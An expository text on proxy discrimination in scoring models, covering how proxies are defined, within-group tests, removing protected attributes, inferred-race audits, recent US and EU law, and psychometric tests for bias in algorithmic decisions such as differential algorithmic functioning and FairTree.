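Even after a developer deletes a protected attribute such as race from the data, a model can score people partly by race if it uses a *proxy* predictor, such as their postcodes. Researchers also use the word "proxy" for an outcome recorded in place of another, such as medical spending in place of medical need, and for the race that auditors infer from names and addresses when they have no data on it. A proxy outcome changes what the model predicts, and inferred race can mislead an audit.

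### What makes a variable a proxy

Almost everyone condemns discrimination by proxy, but Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, found that researchers disagree about what it is. Under the loosest definition, any variable that correlates with a protected attribute is a proxy for it. That includes a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, which correlates with race, even when a doctor uses it to predict the disease itself. The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is unrelated to race in the world as a whole, strongly related to it in the United States, unrelated to it in Georgia and strongly related to it in Atlanta. Variables can also become proxies in combination. For example, the language someone speaks at home predicts whether they are an immigrant much better when the model also includes the country they live in.

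Datta and colleagues proposed a stricter definition in 2017, under which the variable and the attribute must each predict the other. At a gym with separate changing rooms for men and women, the room a person uses is a proxy for sex. Their locker number is not a proxy, because although it predicts their sex just as well as the room does, their sex doesn't predict the number.

Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy causally, as a variable that the protected attribute may influence, directly or through other variables. Tschantz objects that a good proxy need not be an effect of the attribute it stands in for. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might ask applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low medical costs, neither of which causes the other.

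The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination as the use of a variable that helps the decision-maker *because* it reveals the protected attribute. They treat an employer's deliberate use of such a variable as disparate treatment. A learning algorithm may also use one without anyone intending it, because the attribute is related to the outcome and the proxy is related to the attribute. Prince and Schwarcz treat this as a form of disparate impact.

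The table applies three of these definitions to some difficult cases.

| Variable and use | Correlated with the attribute | Influenced by the attribute | Useful because it reveals the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, to predict who can reach high shelves (sex) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Years in the last job, to predict who will quit (sex) | Yes, if women take more career breaks | Yes | Perhaps in part |
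| Postcode, to predict repayment of a loan (race) | Yes, in a segregated city | Yes, if discrimination limits where people can live | Depends on the data |
| Taste in music, to predict job performance (race) | Often | Perhaps, through upbringing | Probably |

Prince and Schwarcz's definition distinguishes between the cases, which correlation and causal influence hardly do. It also matches the common intuition that an employer may ask about height when the shelves are high but should not ask about music. The answer for height would change if the job required strength. Taller applicants are stronger on average, but much of that relation arises because men tend to be both taller and stronger than women, and a lifting test would measure strength directly.

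Tschantz concludes that no definition of a proxy is clearly the right one. A ban on proxies would either rest on an artificially narrow definition or rule out almost all classification. This is a good reason not to use the word in a rule without explaining it. An employer deciding whether to use a particular variable can still ask why it predicts the outcome, and data can often help answer that.

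### The case for removing correlated variables

The common argument for deleting a variable as a proxy for race needs checking at each step: whether the variable correlates with race, whether a model that uses it is therefore judging people by race, and whether deleting it would stop this.

A variable's correlation with a protected attribute is usually real, but it proves little. In a large file, nearly every variable has some relation to race, sex or age, so a developer who deleted them all would have almost nothing left. The developer could delete only the most strongly correlated variables. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a law-review article, suggests that lawmakers could develop caps on the "proxy power" of variables as courts and developers learn more about it. A cap based on correlation alone would probably exclude height from the warehouse job but allow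 a weaker proxy that is irrelevant to the work.

A model can also use a variable that correlates with race without judging people by race. Suppose two employers each have records of 100 A workers and 100 B workers. One employer records whether a worker lives in the north or the south of the city, and the other records whether a worker stayed in their last job for at least three years. The table shows how many workers in each category earned a satisfactory rating.

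| Variable | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the north | 60 of 80 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Lives in the south | 15 of 20 (75%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Three years or more | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Less than three years | 11 of 20 (55%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |

District and time in the last job have the same correlation with group and the same correlation with ratings. A model without group membership will therefore treat them identically, predicting 70% for one category and 55% for the other. But among workers from the same group, district makes no difference to ratings. It helps the model only because it indicates who is likely to belong to B, and using it also lowers the scores of the 20 A workers who live in the south. Time in the last job predicts ratings equally well within each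 group, and once the model has it, group membership does not improve the prediction.

So the employer should check whether the variable predicts the outcome *within* each group. Tschantz derives a similar test from Prince and Schwarcz's definition, under which a variable acts as a proxy if its association with the outcome disappears among people with the same protected attribute. This test requires recording the attribute. Most real variables still predict the outcome within groups, but somewhat less well than across them.

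A variable that passes the test can still make scores unfair. The test has to use the true outcome rather than a biased measure of it. If supervisors look down on people from the south, the district will predict the ratings they give in both groups. The variable must also mean the same thing in each group. Days worked in the past three years might predict who will quit among both men and women, but women who took maternity leave would still score worse for it. This is measurement bias in a predictor, which a variable can have without being a proxy.

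Deleting a variable may not solve the problem. If the employer deletes the district, the applicant's school, commuting time or choice of sports club may give the model the same information. If the employer deletes time in the last job, everyone in the second file gets the same predicted rate of 62.5%. This removes the gap between the groups' average scores, but the 20 B workers who stayed longest, 14 of whom do well, lose their advantage.

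### Deleting the protected attribute itself

Many organisations delete the protected attribute and keep everything else, which computer scientists call *fairness through unawareness*. The philosopher Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, notes that Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, leaves gender out of its scores. He credits such rules with progress against discrimination since the 1960s but considers them a poor guide for statistical models, because a rich dataset almost always contains proxies for whatever the developer removed.

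Hinsch adds that ignoring a protected attribute can hurt the people it should protect. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but pay the same for car insurance where insurers must ignore gender. They may also be better credit risks, although he describes that evidence as inconclusive. He proposes requiring equal predictive values across groups, then judging separately whether the burdens on individuals are proportionate. However, equal predictive values do not protect against a biased outcome measure, as the supervisors' ratings showed earlier.

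Deleting the attribute also changes the weights of the variables that remain. Suppose that each year of experience raises a worker's rating by 1 point in both groups, but that B workers receive 5 points less than A workers with the same experience. A workers average 6 years and B workers 4, with a standard deviation of 2 years within each group, and the groups are equally large. With G equal to 1 for B workers and 0 for A workers, the rating is

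Y = c + 1 × experience − 5 × G + random error.

If the developer removes G, part of its weight moves to experience, by the formula for an omitted variable. Across all workers, each additional year of experience lowers the best linear prediction of G by 0.1, so the new weight is

1 + (−5) × (−0.1) = 1.5.

A third of that weight comes from the link between long experience and belonging to group A, not from the value of experience. As a result, inexperienced A workers get lower scores because they resemble B workers.

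*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes a way to remove such proxy effects while keeping the contested variables. The developer includes the protected attribute when fitting the model, so that the other variables' weights don't absorb its effect, and then averages over the attribute when computing scores. In the example, the developer gives everyone the average value of G, 0.5, and the score becomes c − 2.5 + experience. The table compares this model with the alternatives. Its last column shows how much each model adds to the average squared error in predicting ratings.

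| Model | Points for each year of experience | Gap between average scores in A and B | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With G | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Without G | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Fitted with G, then averaged | 1 | 2 | 6.25 |
| Without G or experience | – | 0 | 16.25 |

Averaging makes the scores slightly less accurate than deleting only G, but deleting experience as well reduces accuracy far more. Whether the remaining 2-point gap is fair depends on whether experience is a fair criterion. Boeschoten and colleagues used nearly the same method for their health scores.

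The method works best if the 5 points come from prejudice. The averaged score is then 2.5 points too low for everybody, so it ranks all workers correctly. If B workers actually perform worse than A workers with the same experience, for instance because they received less training, the score underpredicts A workers' performance by 2.5 points and overpredicts B workers' by the same amount.

Averaging fails if the bias is in a predictor. In the earlier example, unfamiliar software lowered B applicants' test results by 0.5, and a model that included G added the 0.5 back. Averaging instead adds 0.25 to both groups' scores, so a B applicant is again 0.5 behind an equally able A applicant, slightly worse than the 0.47 gap under the blind model. A developer therefore has to know where the bias is before choosing this remedy.

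An auditor can also use the change in weights to test for proxies. If a variable's weight falls when the auditor adds the protected attribute, some of its former weight came from acting as a proxy. Tschantz warns that the result depends on the algorithm. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives a variable a weight of 1 on its own but 0.5 when an identical variable is added, so the test would count each as a proxy for the other. The test is also less reliable if no B worker has as much experience as any A worker, because the separate weights then depend heavily on the assumption that ratings rise in a straight line with experience.

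The law also makes this method harder to use. The developer needs to know everyone's protected attribute to fit the model, and American lenders generally may not ask applicants about race except for mortgages. Even with the data, the developer must use race in training to keep it out of the scores. A law that forbids any use of race might therefore prohibit the averaged model and permit the blind one, in which experience partly stands in for race.

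### Why proxies matter most when the outcome is biased

A proxy can only pass on a relation between group and outcome that exists in the training data. If two groups perform equally well, the ratings are fair and everything else is measured correctly, the district predicts nothing and gets no weight. Suppose instead that two equally large and equally able groups receive ratings from supervisors who mark every B worker down by 0.5. A model that learns from these ratings lowers the score of a person with predictors x by

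0.5 × P(G = B ∣ x),

the size of the bias times the probability that such a person belongs to B. If the predictors reveal nothing about group, this probability is one half for everybody and all scores fall by 0.25, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If the predictors reveal group fully, B's scores fall by 0.5 and A's do not fall at all.

Most files are somewhere in between. Suppose that 80% of each group live in their own district. Someone in the mostly-B district then loses 0.4 and someone in the mostly-A district loses 0.1, whichever group they belong to. The third row of the table adds a second variable that is as informative about group membership as the district is, and is unrelated to the district within each group.

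| Predictors available | Average loss in A | Average loss in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about group | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| One variable that is right for 80% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Two such variables | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Complete information about group | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A collection of weak proxies can therefore do almost as much harm as the attribute itself. But when the bias is in a predictor, the same variables can help. In the software example, including the district in the model would restore part of the lost 0.5 for most B applicants, but would also raise the scores of A applicants who live in the mostly-B district.

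#### Experiments with added bias

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested how biased outcomes and proxies interact. They used five standard tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, which gave eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. In the training data, they changed a share f of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They left the test data unchanged so that the evaluation could detect the effect of the added bias. None of the models received the protected attribute.

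A second model, trained to predict the protected attribute from the other variables, measures the strength of the proxies. Its area under the curve is 0.5 if those variables contain no information about group membership and 1 if they predict it perfectly. The table gives the difference in true positive rates between the advantaged and the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and attribute | Strength of proxies | Gap, no added bias | Gap, f = 20% | Gap, f = 100% |
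|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime in communities, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

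Where proxies were strong, the added bias widened the gap by between 27 and 47 percentage points. In the two datasets with the weakest proxies, it made no significant difference, even when every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group had been reversed. The probable reason appears in the employment data, where the model could not tell the groups apart well, so the true positive rate fell in both, as in the calculation above, where each group lost 0.25. A small gap in such a dataset can therefore mean that the model is wrongly rejecting qualified people from every group.

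The eight combinations differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues therefore also removed variables from two of the datasets one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute. As the remaining variables became less predictive of group membership, the added bias had less effect on the gap. The change was large for sex in the income data and small for race in the employment data, where the proxies were already weak. Without added bias, removing the strongest proxy for marital status considerably reduced the disparities in the income data. Each removal also took away information about the outcome, so part of the improvement may come from a cruder model.

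They also removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data and found, to their surprise, that this usually had little effect. Removing the whole group left the gap at 0.05 in the employment data, but raised it from 0.08 to 0.21 for sex in the income data. When 20% of the group's favourable outcomes were wrong, leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of the eight combinations. This result is uncertain, because in five of those six the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers not to use the result as an excuse for neglecting minorities in their data, and to look for several alternative outcomes instead.

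The experiments treat the original outcomes as correct, including rearrests in the COMPAS data. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to tell a biased dataset from one that accurately records a difference between groups. The developer then faces the same uncertainty as the bank in Baumann's simulations. If the difference is real, strong proxies make the predictions more accurate.

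### Auditing with inferred race

An organisation that may not record race cannot check its variables within racial groups. Auditors often fill the gap with *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*, which estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. Suppose that half of the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and that a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. The estimated chance that a resident with this surname is Black is

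(0.5 × 3)/(0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption fails when relatives settle near one another.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, checked a version that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They gave each voter the most probable label. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of the voters who had reported being Black, and labelled 32% of them white.

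They then compared car insurance premiums. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the groups were based on reported race. Inferring race labels some white voters as Black and some Black voters as white, which should shrink this difference. Xin and colleagues calculated that this mixing alone would reduce it to $1.71, but the audit with inferred race gave $3.42. White people whom the method labels as Black tend to live in places with many Black residents, where premiums are higher, so the method's mistakes are related to premiums. The difference for Hispanic voters fell slightly, from $3.55 with reported race to $3.32 with inferred race.

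The data somewhat exaggerate this problem because the premiums are averages for a standard driver by postcode, age and sex, not what each voter paid. Location therefore influences both the premium and the racial label by design. Even so, an auditor cannot assume that errors in inferred race only make a disparity look smaller. Kallus and colleagues, cited by Xin and colleagues, showed in 2022 that inferred race can generally give only a range of possible values for a disparity.

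### Proxies and the law

In 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the state attorney general's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. Until September 2017, the score Earnest used to decide who could refinance a student loan, and at what interest rate, included the *cohort default rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. One allegation in the settlement text, the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, was that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. It agreed never to use the default rate or a college's rank in its models, and to test the models every year for unfair effects.

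The state's announcement is about AI, but people had chosen this proxy by hand, along with the scorecard's other variables and its weights. The default rate describes an applicant's former classmates, so a borrower with a good income and no missed payments could lose points because others had failed to repay. The settlement gives no figures on whether the rate predicted repayment among applicants of the same race. If the rate did, Earnest could have argued that it was a legitimate predictor, and the state could have asked whether the borrower's own income and payment history would have predicted repayment equally well.

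The state relied on its own consumer law and on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Such a federal claim would now be much harder to bring. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the act, then issued a rule stating that the act does not cover disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, describes this as the first such position in nearly 50 years.

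The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, followed in August by saying it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. It objected that "almost any conceivable policy or practice affects different groups differently". That is true, just as nearly every variable correlates with race, but an unequal effect alone did not make a lender liable under the old doctrine, because the lender could defend a policy by showing a legitimate business reason for it. Disparate treatment remains illegal under both agencies' changes, and that would include choosing a proxy in order to exclude a group.

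Federal and state rules on disparate impact are both being challenged in court. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of community lenders and developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the bureau's rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block it. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports the association's argument that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. A court that accepted this argument might also object to Pope and Sydnor's method, which uses race in training.

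The bureau's rule covers only credit, not employment, and the FTC's statement does not override other federal, state or local laws. Workers can still sue employers over a rule like Duke Power's diploma requirement, even if the government does not.

European law puts more of the duty on developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination. Ceccon and colleagues object that the Act doesn't say how to do this. They offer their measure of proxy strength as a partial answer but suggest no threshold for it. Germany's equal treatment act of 2006, which Hinsch discusses, allows a neutral criterion that disadvantages a group if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. To defend using a school's default rate under that standard, a lender would need evidence that the rate predicts repayment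 within each group and that no variable that does less harm would predict it as well.

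## Testing a machine-learning score for measurement bias

Psychometricians developed tests of bias for questions that people answer, but an employer can also apply them to a trained model. The employer can treat the model's score or decision as a test item and check whether equally able applicants from different groups get the same result, and can also test the model's inputs.

### A decision as a test item

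Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, extend differential item functioning from test questions to an algorithm's decision, D. In place of ability they use a "fair attribute", W, which is one or more variables that can justify the decision. The algorithm shows *differential algorithmic functioning* (DAF) if, at some value of W,

P(D = 1 ∣ W, G = A) ≠ P(D = 1 ∣ W, G = B).

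The DAF is uniform if the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of W, and non-uniform otherwise.

Suppose trained assessors watch each applicant work for a day, and the employer uses their rating as W. The table shows the share of applicants the model would hire at each rating, with two possible versions of group B.

| Assessors' rating | A hired | B hired, uniform DAF | B hired, non-uniform DAF |
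|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 11% | 33% |
| Middle | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| High | 80% | 67% | 67% |

With uniform DAF, an A applicant has twice the odds of being hired as a B applicant at every rating. When DAF is non-uniform, the model favours B among weak applicants and A among strong ones. If the three bands are equally large in both groups, the model then hires half of each group, so comparing overall hiring rates would not reveal the bias.

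Suk and Han adapt three methods. The Mantel–Haenszel test and logistic regression work as they do for test items, with the decision in place of the answer and W in place of the total score. The third method combines several machine-learning models to predict the decision from W alone, then subtracts this prediction from the actual decision to get a residual. A difference between the groups' average residuals indicates uniform DAF, and a difference between their average squared residuals indicates non-uniform DAF. In the last column of the table, the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is exactly 1 and the average residual is zero in both groups, but the average squared residual is 0.19 in A and 0.23 in B.

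In simulations with 1,000 people per group, all three methods detected uniform DAF in more than 95% of runs when the groups' odds differed by a factor of about 1.5. When one group had the advantage in one half of the range of W and the other group had it in the other half, logistic regression detected the DAF in 88% of runs and the squared residuals method in 86%. The Mantel–Haenszel test detected it in only 5%, no higher than its false-alarm rate.

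#### Repeating kindergarten

Suk and Han tried the methods on an algorithm they had built to help teachers decide which children should repeat kindergarten. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the records of 11,532 American pupils. Its 60 predictors included sex, race and the results of six tests in reading, mathematics and general knowledge. For W, they combined the six test results into one factor score. They then varied the predicted probability at which the algorithm would hold a child back, from 0.25 to 0.50.

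The share of children held back differed by sex, race, ethnicity and poverty at every cutoff. At cutoffs up to 0.40, all three methods also found DAF by sex, race and ethnicity, so children with the same test results had different chances of repeating the year. Only the residual method found DAF by poverty. None of the methods found DAF above 0.40, and Suk and Han conclude that a higher cutoff can remove it from the algorithm.

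That conclusion is too strong. Fewer children are held back at a higher cutoff, so the tests have less evidence, and a non-significant result does not show that the groups' chances are equal. The DAF at lower cutoffs may not mean the algorithm is unfair, either. Schools hold children back for immaturity as well as for poor results, and W covers only the results. If boys are less mature than girls with the same test results, the algorithm could show DAF by sex without treating equally ready children differently. Suk and Han accept that DAF is a reason to investigate an algorithm, not proof that it is unfair.

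### Choosing what to match people on

The six test results in W were also among the algorithm's predictors. Matching people on a variable built from the model's inputs can't reveal a bias in those inputs or show that an important input is missing. In the earlier omitted-variable example, the model used technical ability, X, but not client skill, which mattered equally for the job and averaged 0.6 standard deviations higher in B. X measures technical ability equally well in both groups, so it passes every test of measurement invariance. An auditor who matched applicants on X would also miss the omission, because the model gives everyone with the same X the same score.

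The auditor can detect the omission by matching people on an independent measure of performance. Among people who perform equally well, those from B owe more of their performance to client skill, so their X is 0.3 lower on average. The model gives X a weight of 0.5, so they score 0.15 lower on average than equally good applicants from A. The auditor could detect the omission from the assessors' ratings only if the assessors watched applicants deal with clients.

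An independent measure may also be biased. Suppose the software lowers B applicants' scores by 5 points and the assessors, out of prejudice, also rate B applicants 5 points too low. A B applicant with the same rating as an A applicant is then 5 points more able, but the software removes those 5 points, so their scores match and the model passes the test. If the employer replaces the software but keeps the prejudiced ratings, the corrected score will appear to favour B by 5 points.

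Random error in the matching variable also distorts the comparison when the groups' averages differ. Suppose the ratings are as noisy as the test in the earlier example, where B applicants were on average 0.2 less able than A applicants with the same result. A score that measured ability perfectly would then look biased against B by 0.2. The employer can reduce this error by averaging several assessors' ratings, or by estimating ability from several measures with a factor model.

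### Groups within groups

A model can pass an audit by race and another by sex and still treat some combinations of the two unfairly. Suppose that, among applicants with the same rating, it selects 60% of men and 50% of women in racial group A, and 50% of men and 60% of women in racial group B. If the four subgroups are equally large, the model selects 55% of each racial group and 55% of each sex.

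*Evaluating Intersectional Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making Using Intersectional Differential Algorithmic Functioning* (Suk and Han, 2024) calls this *interactive DAF*. It occurs when, among people with the same W, the relation between the decision and one protected attribute depends on another protected attribute. Logistic regression can test for it by including terms that multiply the two attributes.

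Whether an interaction exists can depend on whether researchers compare groups by ratios or by differences. Suppose a model hires 40% of men and 20% of women in group A, and 20% of men and 10% of women in group B. Women are hired at half the rate of men in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But the gap between men and women is 20 percentage points in A and 10 in B, so there is an interaction on the difference scale. Suk and Han let researchers choose the scale, and researchers should choose it before seeing the results.

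These tests need a lot of data. In simulations with two yes-or-no attributes, logistic regression detected an interaction in 80% of runs with 500 people in each of the four subgroups, and in 98% of runs with 1,000 in each. A second method, which shrinks small effects to zero and should suit audits with many attributes, detected it in less than half of the runs with 500 per subgroup. An employer who wanted 500 people in every combination of five ethnic groups, two sexes and three age bands would need 15,000 applicants.

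### Machine-learning measurement bias

Many models are meant to produce scores that match an existing measure. A company might train a model on recorded job interviews to give each candidate the rating a human interviewer would have given. Tay, Woo and colleagues (2022), in *A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine Learning Measurement Bias*, call such a model biased if people with the same recorded outcome get different scores depending on their group, or if the model is more accurate for one group than for another. The first condition is close to a violation of separation.

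Tay and colleagues describe four ways to test for this bias:

- The auditor can compare the scores of people from each group who have the same outcome. This is the most direct test, but it needs enough people at each level.
- The auditor can check whether the gap between the groups' average scores is larger or smaller than the gap between their average outcomes. This test can miss a model that overrates a group's weak members and underrates its strong ones.
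- The auditor can compare accuracy, for example through the correlation between score and outcome. But a correlation also depends on how much people differ. If errors have a standard deviation of 10 points in both groups, and ability has one of 10 in A and 5 in B, the correlation between score and ability is 0.71 in A and 0.45 in B.
- The auditor can fit a regression between outcomes and scores and test whether the groups need separate lines.

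All four treat the recorded outcome as correct, so Tay and colleagues advise checking it first with the ordinary tests of invariance. If the outcome fails, researchers can drop the biased items or use a partially invariant model. They then examine each stage at which bias can enter the model. People from different groups may present themselves differently in the setting where the data are collected, or express the same trait through different behaviour. Reviews have found, for instance, that women smile and nod more than men in interviews. Software may also record the same behaviour less accurately for some groups. Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) report in *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go* that automatic transcription makes more mistakes with Black speakers than with white ones. Finally, during training, the model may use or weight the variables differently for each group.

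Tay and colleagues count using different weights for different groups as bias, even if equally able people end up with equal scores, because the model then measures the groups differently. That seems too strict. When unfamiliar software lowered B applicants' results by 0.5, only the model that added 0.5 back for B treated equally able people alike. Tay and colleagues concede that separate models may sometimes be a way to correct biased data, and ask developers to justify them.

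#### The video-interview study

Companies already use software to score recorded interviews. *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) tested a model of this kind on 511 students, 62% of them women, who recorded answers to six questions for an imaginary job. At least three trained raters judged each student on seven qualities, and a random forest learned to predict the average ratings from about 7,900 features of the students' words, voices and faces. The model did not receive the students' sex, but features such as vocal pitch reveal it.

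The table gives the gap between women's and men's averages in standard deviations. A positive number means women scored higher. The last two columns show the lower of the two sexes' selection rates divided by the higher if an employer selected the top 10%.

| Quality | Gap in ratings | Gap in model's scores | Gap if the model had both averages right | Selection ratio, ratings | Selection ratio, model |
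|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.22 | – | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stability | −0.36 | −0.66 | −1.16 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Hireability | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

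Booth and colleagues read the wider gaps in the model's scores as evidence of possible bias for every quality except agreeableness, which the model could not predict at all. They add that the narrow range of the scores may contribute to the gaps, and a short calculation suggests that it contributes a lot. The standard deviation of a well-calibrated model's predictions equals that of the ratings multiplied by the correlation between the two. For hireability, that correlation is 0.43, so if a model got both sexes' averages exactly right, a gap of 0.11 standard deviations in the ratings would become 0.11/0.43, or 0.26, in its scores, because the same difference is divided by a smaller standard deviation. The fourth column applies this rule to each quality, but the results are approximate because the study reports rank correlations.

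By this standard, the narrower range is enough to explain the result for openness, and the model's gaps for emotional stability and conscientiousness are smaller than expected. Extraversion is the clearest case of possible bias, since its gap is more than twice what the narrower range would produce. The model was also less accurate for women on extraversion, with a correlation of 0.42 against 0.54 for men, but with only about 317 women and 189 men, this difference could be due to chance.

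The selection ratios are uncertain too. For hireability, selecting by the ratings would choose 10% of each sex, while selecting by the model's scores would choose 11% of the women and 8% of the men. The model's ratio of men's to women's selection rates, 0.7, fails the 80 percent rule, but the difference amounts to about four men. The study did not test the ratings for bias, so it cannot show whether the raters favoured women's way of presenting themselves.

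### Searching for the affected group

These tests require the auditor to choose the groups in advance. Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts a psychometric method that looks for them. The auditor supplies each person's predicted and recorded outcome, along with characteristics such as age, sex and education. To test age, FairTree sorts people from youngest to oldest and computes each person's error, Rᵢ, as the prediction minus the recorded outcome. It then adds up the errors in that order, after subtracting the average error R̄:

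S(k) = (1/(σ√n)) × Σ (Rᵢ − R̄), summed over the k youngest people,

where n is the number of people and σ the standard deviation of the errors. If the errors are unrelated to age, the sum stays near zero. If it ever goes beyond 1.36 in either direction, the result is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that 100 of 400 applicants are under 25, and that the model underrates only them, by 5 points. The average error is −1.25, so each young applicant adds about −3.75 to the sum, which reaches −375 after the first 100 people. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 10.2 and by 20, the square root of the number of applicants, gives about −1.8. FairTree splits the applicants at the age where the sum is furthest from zero and repeats the search within each part. A similar sum of squared errors shows whether the predictions are less reliable for some people. Debelak suggests changing the training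 method when predictions are systematically too low, but collecting more data when they are unreliable.

In simulations based on essay scoring, FairTree raised a false alarm in no more than 5% of runs. In every run, it detected a penalty that applied only to boys who wrote about one topic. When the penalty depended on the topic alone, but boys and girls tended to choose different topics, FairTree always detected a problem but singled out the topic as the cause in only 66% of runs.

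Debelak also tried FairTree on census data, where a model predicted who earned more than $50,000. He added a constant error to the predictions for people under 25 and random noise for those who worked more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both errors and did not flag a meaningless control variable. But it labelled each error as a mixture of systematic and random error, probably because even minor deviations are statistically significant in a sample of about 9,000 people. When he grouped ages by decade, as some rival methods require, FairTree placed the break at 35 instead of 25.

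FairTree measures errors against the recorded outcome, so it cannot find bias that the model learned from that outcome. If the score and the assessors' ratings use the same scale, an auditor could run the same search on the difference between them.

#### Small groups

Small groups are hard to audit with any method. In Debelak's simulations with 500 people and a gap of 0.25 points on a four-point scale, FairTree detected the gap in 91% of runs when the affected group had 100 members but in only 32% when it had 50. An employer with 50 applicants from B would usually miss a bias of this size against them.

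With 50 B applicants, 450 A applicants and errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the gap extends about 3 points either way. An auditor who finds no gap therefore still cannot rule out a bias of 2 or 3 points. Combining several years of applicants would narrow the interval, if the model and the applicants have not changed much.

#### Models as test-takers

*Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* uses psychometrics differently, treating a set of models as the test-takers and people as the test items. A model's response to each person is a fairness score, which in the main version is 1 minus the change in the model's prediction when the researcher switches that person's protected attribute. For example, a model that gives a woman a 70% chance of a job, but would give her 60% if her file said she was a man, scores 0.9 on her. An item-response model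 then estimates how fair each model is and which people are hardest to treat fairly.

This can help an agency compare models from several companies, but it does not test for measurement bias. A model that never receives the protected attribute gets a perfect score of 1 for every person, even if it relies on postcodes or biased test results. The auditor can use other fairness measures in the framework, and the choice of measure limits how informative the results are.

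### Testing and modelling the inputs

An employer that suspects measurement bias in the inputs can test for it before training if it has several indicators of each construct. It fits a factor model to the indicators, estimates each person's θ, and trains the machine-learning model on this estimate instead of the separate indicators. It can do the same for the outcome, as Boeschoten and colleagues did for health need. The employer then has to decide whether the factor model should have the same parameters in both groups.

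Kraus and Kern (2024), in *Measurement Modeling of Predictors and Outcomes in Algorithmic Fairness*, compare two models. A *group-overarching* model uses the same intercepts and loadings for everybody, so any difference between the groups' indicators carries over to the estimates of θ. A *group-specific* model estimates all parameters separately and puts each group on its own scale, so both groups have the same average θ even if their indicators differ.

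In simulations, a model predicted patients' health from three health indicators and an estimate of their healthcare costs. Each dataset had 1,000 patients, and the link between race and costs was varied across 61 strengths, from none to very strong. When the cost estimate and the outcome were both group-overarching, predictions meant nearly the same thing for both groups. With the group-specific cost estimate, predictions became less fair as the real difference in costs grew. When one group made up only about 15% of patients, the errors grew most for that group. A regression that could include either or both cost estimates included the group-overarching one in all 61 datasets and the group-specific one in 12.

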